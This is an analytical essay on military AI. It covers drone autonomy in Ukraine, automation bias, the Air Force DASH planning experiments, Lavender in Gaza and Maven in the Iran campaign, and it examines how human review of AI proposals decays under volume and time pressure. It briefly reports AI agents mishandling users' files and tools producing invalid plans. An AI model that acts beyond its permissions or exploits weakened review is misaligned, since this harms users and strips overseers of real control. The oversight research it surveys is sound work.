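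Hegseth's speech was mostly about procurement, although the command's name suggests a headquarters that runs wars by machine. He said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that maximises "the ability to adapt", rather than the success of one type of drone. The plan is to put engineers and entrepreneurs in touch with soldiers, and to move decisions about money closer to frontline units. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, likewise described the target as an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology.

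The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to an initial level of readiness. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating a commander. Under the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap unmanned forces on a large scale "while winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than America does. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

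A country that wants 100,000 drones cannot easily train 100,000 pilots, so cheap mass production creates demand for software that needs less supervision, even if the rival is slow. If the command succeeds, people may make fewer decisions per weapon, and the stated reason will be numbers and cost more than an enemy's reaction time.

The Pentagon's recent orders on defence against drones have a similar emphasis. In October, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The order aimed to shorten the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. But how long the army takes to buy a weapon has little to do with how long a soldier has to identify a drone.

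### China's "battlefield singularity"

Chinese officers have made the argument about combat speed more directly. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing, wrote in the military's official newspaper that AI would keep increasing the pace of battle until it reached a "singularity", after which the human brain could no longer cope with the changing situation and people would have to give most decisions to intelligent machines. Chen treated this loss of human decision-making as something that technology would force on armies.

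Elsa Kania, an American researcher, introduced the idea to many English-speaking readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She found that Chinese strategists had closely studied American plans for military AI, and that the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had deeply impressed them. If Chinese officers wanted automation because the Americans were planning it, that is some evidence of imitation. But AlphaGo's victory was a public demonstration by a British company, and it could have persuaded both militaries to pursue automation without either copying the other.

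Kania also thought that China's leaders might hesitate to give machines much authority, since the Communist Party insists on central control of the armed forces. A newspaper article by one officer does not show what the army has adopted, and China keeps its operational regulations secret. Its published official texts are more cautious. The 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon and warned of a growing technological gap between China's forces and the world's leading ones. This worry about a rival's progress supports buying better equipment more than making faster decisions in battle.

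In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. A second paper, in 2022, proposed banning only autonomous weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. A weapon with an off switch would therefore not be banned, even if nobody had time to use it. China's public position and Directive 3000.09 thus both allow a great deal of delegation without acknowledging any.

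British policy also justifies automatic fire by the speed of the incoming weapon, not by how the enemy makes decisions. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but rejected constant real-time supervision because it would sometimes be an unnecessary constraint. Its example was a warship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences might have to fire faster than a person could react.

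Official texts from three countries agree that some combat decisions may have to be made faster than people can make them, but only a few give a rival's automated decisions as the reason. Chen's article predicts a world where that is the reason. The revised American targeting doctrine may already treat it as a reason for policy, if press reports are accurate. Public doctrine is a weak guide to motives, because a ministry has reasons to call its own weapons defensive and its rivals reckless. Planners may consider enemy software without saying so, and a general may speak of a race with a rival when a weapon was bought for other reasons.

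### When the drone loses its pilot

The war in Ukraine is a better test, because both armies build, lose and redesign drones within months. Pilots steer most of the small attack drones there by live video. The video and commands usually travel by radio, so the enemy can break the connection by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone descends towards its target, often in the last few hundred metres.

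Engineers responded with software that guides the drone over this final stretch. The pilot flies the drone near a tank and marks the tank on the screen, and the drone follows the image the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Gains that large give an army reason to want the software even if it isn't concerned about machine speed.

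In the directive's terms, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank. That decision is still fresh because it comes only seconds before the strike, although the pilot may not be able to cancel it. Some drones go further. Tan cites Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets by itself. Tan also describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. According to Ukraine's security service, pilots flew the drones, but software could take over and complete the mission if a drone lost its signal.

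Jamming gives armies a reason to automate drones that is unrelated to the speed of human thought, because even a pilot who could decide in a millisecond cannot control a drone without a connection to it. A simple jammer that a soldier switches on in the morning and leaves running creates the same need for autonomy as a faster or more sophisticated one. Horowitz thinks the American military may face this problem on a larger scale in the Pacific, where it expects to fight without reliable communications.

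The two causes also have different remedies. A better radio may keep pilots in control if the problem is lost contact, but not if they are too slow. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot jam. Russia was the first to use them widely, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. This is a clear case of emulation under intense pressure, and it shows that competition can also spread methods that preserve human decisions. There is still a case for autonomy, because the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

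Speed does matter when drones intercept other drones, because an interceptor chasing a fast target has only moments to correct its course. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that Russia and Ukraine are both rapidly deploying attack drones and interceptors that use AI. As in missile defence, the task is to hit an object in the air, usually with nobody aboard, and a mistake does less harm than one in a street full of people. Delegating decisions to interceptors is therefore relatively safe, unless friendly aircraft are in the way, as they were in 2003.

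The evidence from Ukraine thus supports the argument's conclusion better than its premises. People are making fewer decisions during some attacks, partly because each army is responding to what the other does. But lost radio links explain much of the change, and a shortage of pilots probably explains some of it. The armies would have developed much of the same software even if they had faced only slow, human opponents with good jammers.

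### A competition to adopt

Scharre thinks the contest between America and China is mainly about which military can make good use of AI. In the interview with Rodriguez, he disputed officials' claims that AI was their top priority, pointing to its small share of the defence budget. He guessed that the leading American laboratories were 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones, while the American military was five or perhaps ten years behind both. If he is right, the laboratories' lead gives the American military little advantage, because it will need several more years to use what they have built.

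The history of earlier weapons partly supports this view. Scharre notes that armies gained less from having tanks or aircraft first than from working out how to use them, and that cavalry officers were slow to do so. He expects it will take decades to move to large, cooperating swarms that people direct only in general terms, like a coach on the sidelines. The outcome will depend on what works in battle, which militaries seldom know until they fight.

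Scharre spoke in October 2025, and both AI and American policy have changed quickly since. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days is an attempt to remove the five- or ten-year delay that Scharre's reasoning depends on. Ukraine also shows that an army can adopt new weapons in months when its survival is at stake.

Other delays will be harder to remove. An attack planned by software still requires aircraft, explosives, spare parts and trained units, and a new headquarters for autonomous warfare will take a year to reach even initial readiness. The forecast of decades may be too long for drones that pick their own targets, which already exist, but about right for whole armies that fight faster than their commanders can follow.

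Competition to adopt these weapons would put pressure on human judgement earlier than the argument assumes. An official who fears falling behind in adoption has reason to hurry the engineers, testers and lawyers who examine a weapon before it reaches the officer who approves strikes, but no reason to hurry that officer. The Tornado's crew died partly because someone had set the classification criteria too broadly before the war, when there was still time to reconsider them.

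## When approval stops being oversight

The argument's fourth premise is that people who cut their deliberation to keep up with a rival lose judgement as well as delay. That depends on what they cut. Dropping a redundant signature does no harm, but dropping the only phone call to a unit on the ground may make the review worthless. Judgement can also disappear while the approval step stays in place, as it largely did for the Patriot crew that fired at the British Tornado.

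### What a reviewer needs

A person reviewing a machine's proposals can change the outcome only if they have enough time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approval is a formality, even if many people sign.

The time for review has to come before the action. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for permission after it has done something irreversible, the request is only a notification and gives the person no control.

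Independent information is evidence other than the machine's own account of its proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

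A competent reviewer can recognise a bad proposal, usually because they could have done the work themselves. The reviewer's authority has to include the freedom to refuse a proposal without being penalised. A reviewer whose boss treats every refusal as a delay will soon refuse less often.

These conditions can fail separately. Knight Capital's staff had time and authority, but not information they could interpret. In a contest of speed, reviewers lose time first. They then tend to lose independent information too, because they are too hurried to look for other evidence and rely on the machine's summary.

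### A thousand proposals a day

Suppose an organisation employs 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and its software sends them 1,000 proposals a day. Together they have 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes for each proposal, if nobody takes a break. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 320 proposals, or 32 per cent, and that share falls if the number of proposals grows but the number of reviewers doesn't.

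| Proposals a day | Minutes for each | Share that 20 reviewers can check properly | Reviewers needed to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 32% | 63 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 | 16% | 125 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 8% | 250 |

The shortage disappears if people approve quickly. Some Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each target in Gaza. At that pace, one reviewer clears 1,440 proposals in a shift, and two of the 20 reviewers could handle the doubled volume.

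A manager whose volume has doubled can hire another 105 people, leave most proposals unexamined or hold them back, or let the checks get shorter. Shorter checks need no budget or explicit decision, since each reviewer just works a little faster than the day before. The manager's figures may even improve, because the backlog is gone and every proposal has a signature. Oversight could erode this way without anyone choosing it, and even without a faster enemy, if the organisation's own software produces more. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of agents can fail.

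Reviewers can also concentrate on the proposals most likely to be wrong, though how well this works depends on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. The 20 reviewers in the example could keep up with the second system but not the first. An organisation that buys software on accuracy alone will therefore not know how many reviewers it needs.

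### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is easiest to see when an expert gets something right alone and then switches to a wrong answer on a machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images.

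The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, which also offset some of the harm from the time limit. But they abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent found in other medical fields. The time limit made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the AI, but it did not make these reversals more common. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

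These results support only part of the fourth premise. Time pressure made the experts less independent, but even when hurried they did better with the AI than without it. Some earlier studies reviewed by Rosbach and colleagues found that people rely on automation more when time is short, while others found that they rely on it less.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

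They changed it 23 per cent of the time. With advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it. If so, a short introductory course could make a crew more likely to defer to its software.

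The experiment provides weaker evidence about time pressure. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but these rounds combined less time with worse images and always came last. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much advice influences people, not how often it misleads them. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel would do this job, but even junior personnel would get more training than five practice rounds.

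Effort also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Many approval systems create the same problem, because refusing takes a written explanation while approving takes one click.

The strongest evidence against a general automation bias comes from experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. When experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Air-defence crews are experts with a great deal at stake, so the results from online workers probably overstate their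 bias under normal conditions. They may not overstate it when a crew has only seconds to decide.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Many software developers now supervise machines as part of their job. They often give an AI agent a task, approve some of its actions as it works, and check the code it produces.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people as they reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, and tended to fall most among those whose approval rates rose most. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become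 more lenient across the board.

This looks like people getting used to approving, but the agents were also updated during those months. If their code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality, so they could not rule this out. Even in their latest reviews, the reviewers approved only 42 per cent of the agents' work.

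*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that controlled the quality of the code. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread evidence of the defect.

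Professionals use a similar shortcut. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Passing tests are useful evidence, but a reviewer who checks nothing else adds little to what the tests show.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some of its actions without looking closely. Reviewing the code is not enough to check those actions, because some, such as deleting data or reading a password file, may leave no trace in it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not, though they may simply have used agents more. The developers were describing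 their own habits, and some may have overstated how careful they were.

These people stopped looking closely because the agents were usually right, the requests kept coming, and checking was tedious. None of them was competing with a machine. Competition could make each of these pressures worse, but an organisation with no rivals would face them too.

### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less practice the person gets. When it fails, usually in a difficult case, the person is out of practice and may not know what the machine was doing.

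Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them. They cite studies linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and warn that beginners who start out with agents may never learn the skills to catch an agent's mistakes. Evidence on agents themselves is still early. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code.

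Another of the 12 gave a reason for carrying on anyway: people who don't use AI tools fall behind "because others are using AI tools". This comes close to the argument's third premise, although the rivals were other people with the same tools. It also suggests that the loss of judgement may come years after the competitive pressure that caused it. Reviewers in the first month of a race for speed still have the skills they learned by doing the work, but after five years they would have lost those skills, and giving them back their 30 minutes per case would not restore them.

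In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that better training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. Regular practice without the machine is an obvious remedy for lost skill, but it is tempting to cut because it takes time from operations.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

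The US Air Force has tested whether AI can speed up military planning without making it worse. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), battle managers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with software companies that build tools for them. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

In the first experiment, in spring 2025, crews worked through a simulated battle without help and then similar ones with the new tools. According to the Air Force's account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), decisions took about a seventh of the time with the tools, which made about as many errors as people. Because the crews worked without the tools first, practice may explain some of the speedup.

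The second experiment, in July 2025, involved matching weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily approve such a plan because every item in it looks normal.

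The best-known result comes from the third experiment, in September 2025. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, as saying that the AI's recommendations were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people, who typically took about 19 minutes.

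The Air Force's account does not define "valid" or name the people who judged the plans, though Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated them itself. The closest published criterion comes from the first experiment, which had a different task. There, the goal was to find actions that were "possible, permissible, and desirable" against a target, within limits such as the rules of engagement. "Valid" therefore seems to mean that Air Force evaluators thought a plan would work in a simulated scenario. That is a reasonable test of planning, but it is not evidence of how the plans would turn out in a war.

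Ohlund also gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and forgot some of it under pressure, whereas the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted all of it for its software. The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, and drawing up these plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

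Even so, the figures seriously challenge the fourth premise. If they held in practice, an officer who approved the best tool's plans without reading them would send out fewer bad plans than one who relied on human staff. In that case, the human judgement lost by hurrying would have been worse than the machine's.

One reply is that a single fault in a machine can cause many mistakes. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reported that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations in the second experiment were valid, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. That fault had therefore made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid, whereas a tired planner gets one plan wrong at a time. A tactically valid plan can also be a mistake, because the attack would widen the war or because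 negotiators are about to reach a ceasefire.

Comparing human planners with AI planners also doesn't show how well people review an AI's plans. The Air Force does not appear to have published how often officers spotted the AI's invalid plans, the figure that matters most for oversight.

### Fast experts, slow formalities and saved time

A fast decision can be a good one. An experienced officer may see at a glance that a plan sends a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles, where a novice would need half an hour with a map. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with well-timed interventions. This skill depends on regularly finding out whether your decisions were right. Programmers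 often find out within minutes, but air-defence crews get little of this feedback because they almost never face a real attack.

A slow review can also involve little scrutiny. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent submitting code and a human reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as the number of comments fell. The code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. Requiring a day between proposal and approval would not help if nobody read the proposal before approving it.

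People also don't have to check everything. If a fault affects one recommendation in five, a random sample of 20 will include at least one bad recommendation about 99 times in 100, and a competent reviewer can then stop the whole batch. Sampling is much less effective for rare mistakes. Twenty reviewers who properly check 320 of 1,000 proposals between them will miss a single fatal error about two times in three, unless something directs them to it. Sampling also helps little if the organisation acts on the other proposals before the reviewers find the fault.

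The best argument for automation is that it gives people more time for the cases that need it. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on DASH, says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that well-designed tools free up operators' mental resources. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that people could steer outperformed agents working alone, so spending the saved time on supervision can improve results.

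Organisations may use the time that tools save to produce more output. A larger experiment in May 2026 combined tools from the earlier ones. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted by Henley (2026) in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool could do five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each. The team could instead have done two taskings and spent the rest of the hour questioning them. Ten minutes may be plenty if the software did only the tedious work, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. But an organisation that measures its success in taskings per hour is unlikely to use the saved time to question them.

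### Signs that oversight is real

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can repair the damage. An approval button alone is not enough. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants showed.

Refusal rates are the easiest figures to collect. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the proposals, so interpreting it requires an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If 10 per cent of proposals are bad and reviewers refuse 1 per cent, they let through at least nine in every ten bad proposals. What happens after a refusal also matters, because reviewers lack the authority to refuse if superiors routinely overturn their refusals or the software sends the same proposal to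 other reviewers until someone accepts it.

Time per case should include only the time a reviewer spends examining the case, not its wait in the queue. Averages can mislead, because a competent reviewer may settle an easy case in seconds. Comparing the times for easy and difficult cases is more informative. If a reviewer spends the same 20 seconds on a routine proposal and on one with contradictory evidence, the evidence is probably not affecting the decision.

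Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person check the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, and rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the agents' code. Occasionally testing reviewers without the software would show whether they still have the skill to disagree with it.

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The errors have to be plausible and pass the automatic checks, like the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and some should be of a kind new to the reviewers. With ten planted among each day's 1,000 proposals, an organisation would have about 50 results after a working week, enough to tell reviewers who catch nine in ten from reviewers who catch half. It could then repeat the test with twice as many proposals and the same staff. A military would have to do this in exercises, or block the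 planted proposals from reaching a weapon.

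## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran in 2026 are the two best-documented cases of people approving targets that software had helped to find. They are also a good test of the argument that competing with machines makes people decide like machines. No public evidence suggests that Hamas or Iran had a faster automated way of choosing targets, so if officers in these wars deliberated less, the cause was probably something other than a machine rival.

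### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military used one system mainly for buildings and another for people. The first, the Gospel, recommends buildings that militants are thought to use. The military described it on its website in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly, with the aim for its recommendations to fully match what a human analyst would identify.

Lavender, the system that picked out people, became widely known in April 2024 through an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned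 what known members had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target, and lowering it made the list longer. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. The army had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to an armed group. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the people wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name.

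The figure of about 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of the time they spent on each name before authorising a strike. Their main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. This officer did dozens of checks a day and felt they had "zero added-value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name, so most of the errors would have passed.

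Getting from choosing a person to bombing a house took longer than twenty seconds. It also involved finding where the person lived, estimating how many civilians were there and choosing a bomb. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The officers said the strike sometimes came hours later without a new check, and by then he might have left.

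It is also unclear whether the officer was short of time. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. The officer may have had plenty of other work, but five minutes per name would still have fitted into a working day. A team of 20 could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 39 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes might be far too little to investigate whether somebody is a militant, but it is enough time to do more than listen to a voice. The officers seem to have stopped looking closely at least partly because their superiors no longer required it.

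The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

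A database that combines intelligence on many people and ranks them could fit both descriptions, so part of the dispute is about words. The flat denial of prediction is harder to accept, because the Guardian also reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described using machine learning to find unknown militants from their similarity to known ones. That officer also insisted that people made the decisions. The main disagreement is therefore about how carefully people checked. Records of how long analysts spent on each name could largely settle it, but the military has not published any. The six officers knew the work at first hand and described it in similar terms, but they cannot establish how common a 20-second check was across the army, or how long it remained normal.

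### How Maven moves a target towards a strike

The American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, which the Pentagon started to build software that would search drone footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that intelligence analysts used to spend 16-hour days looking for small anomalies in this footage (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

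American forces were using Maven in combat by 2019. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes its role in the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge during the raid whether the people in it were a threat.

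As well as searching video, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An object that the software detects, or a site from an existing database, becomes a possible target. Staff then move it through a series of on-screen steps for commanders to consider. The software can suggest which unit is best placed to strike, which weapon it should use and the direction of attack.

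Military leaders say that people make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, by then head of US Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But software has already processed much of what those people see. A commander choosing between three proposed attacks may not see a fourth option, or the intelligence that would rule out all three.

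Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of this process, but accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may describe the same work, because a model that summarises intelligence on a site can strongly influence whether the site becomes a target without formally nominating it.

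The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people must approve a target, how senior they are or how long they usually take. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS in March that he did not know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that one always was, though neither man's statement covers what that person checks.

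### From days into seconds

The campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. In his written statement, Stanley credited Maven and a related data system with helping the American military hit "upwards of 13,000 targets" and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". At the hearing, he gave the period as 38 days, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. That is an average of about 340 targets a day.

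Stanley's statement does not define where the "days into seconds" timeline starts or stops, and he does not say that officers now decide in seconds whether to bomb something. A page later, he says that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. Both figures can be true if they measure different steps. Searching stored images for a type of missile launcher could once have taken analysts days, and software can do it in seconds. Synchronising probably means agreeing which targets to hit, in what order, and with which aircraft and weapons, which requires many people to coordinate.

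Other officials' descriptions fit this reading. Cooper said AI helped staff sift through data and, immediately afterwards, that it could cut "processes" that took hours or days to seconds. Stanley, in a Palantir video described by KTVZ, recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Removing that work saves time and takes away no judgement, unless people used to notice mistakes while copying the details.

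The number of strikes isn't enough to work out how long people spent on each one either. With a thousand targets in a day, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example would have under ten minutes for each, but 200 would have more than an hour and a half. Central Command has not published the number of reviewers. Planners had also prepared many of the targets before the war, so a strike may have come weeks or years after somebody first proposed the target.

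The totals are not directly comparable, because Stanley counted targets while Kane and Chaudhry give 13,000 as the number of strikes, and one target can take several strikes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration in which Stanley said the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. These figures show that the campaign was very large and fast, but they do not measure how well anyone reviewed it.

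### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives a toll of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Bloomberg's investigation, which Torpey summarises, gives the most detailed account of the cause. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reported, but the Pentagon had still not released them in September and said the incident remained under investigation. The account below therefore relies largely on unnamed officials, though they agree on the basic error.

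American databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of the neighbouring base, but by 2017 it seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

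In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the strike never saw the note. Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. The staff had expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it was unclear why. They seem to have believed that the software had made a check that nobody had made. This differs from the usual test of automation bias, which is whether people accept a machine's wrong answer over their own right one.

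A second account puts more of the blame on haste. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts about this. That is hard to reconcile completely with Bloomberg's account of staff waiting for the software to warn them. The alerts may have been in a different program, or reached commanders but not the staff using Maven. If people saw the warnings and went ahead, better software would not have helped much.

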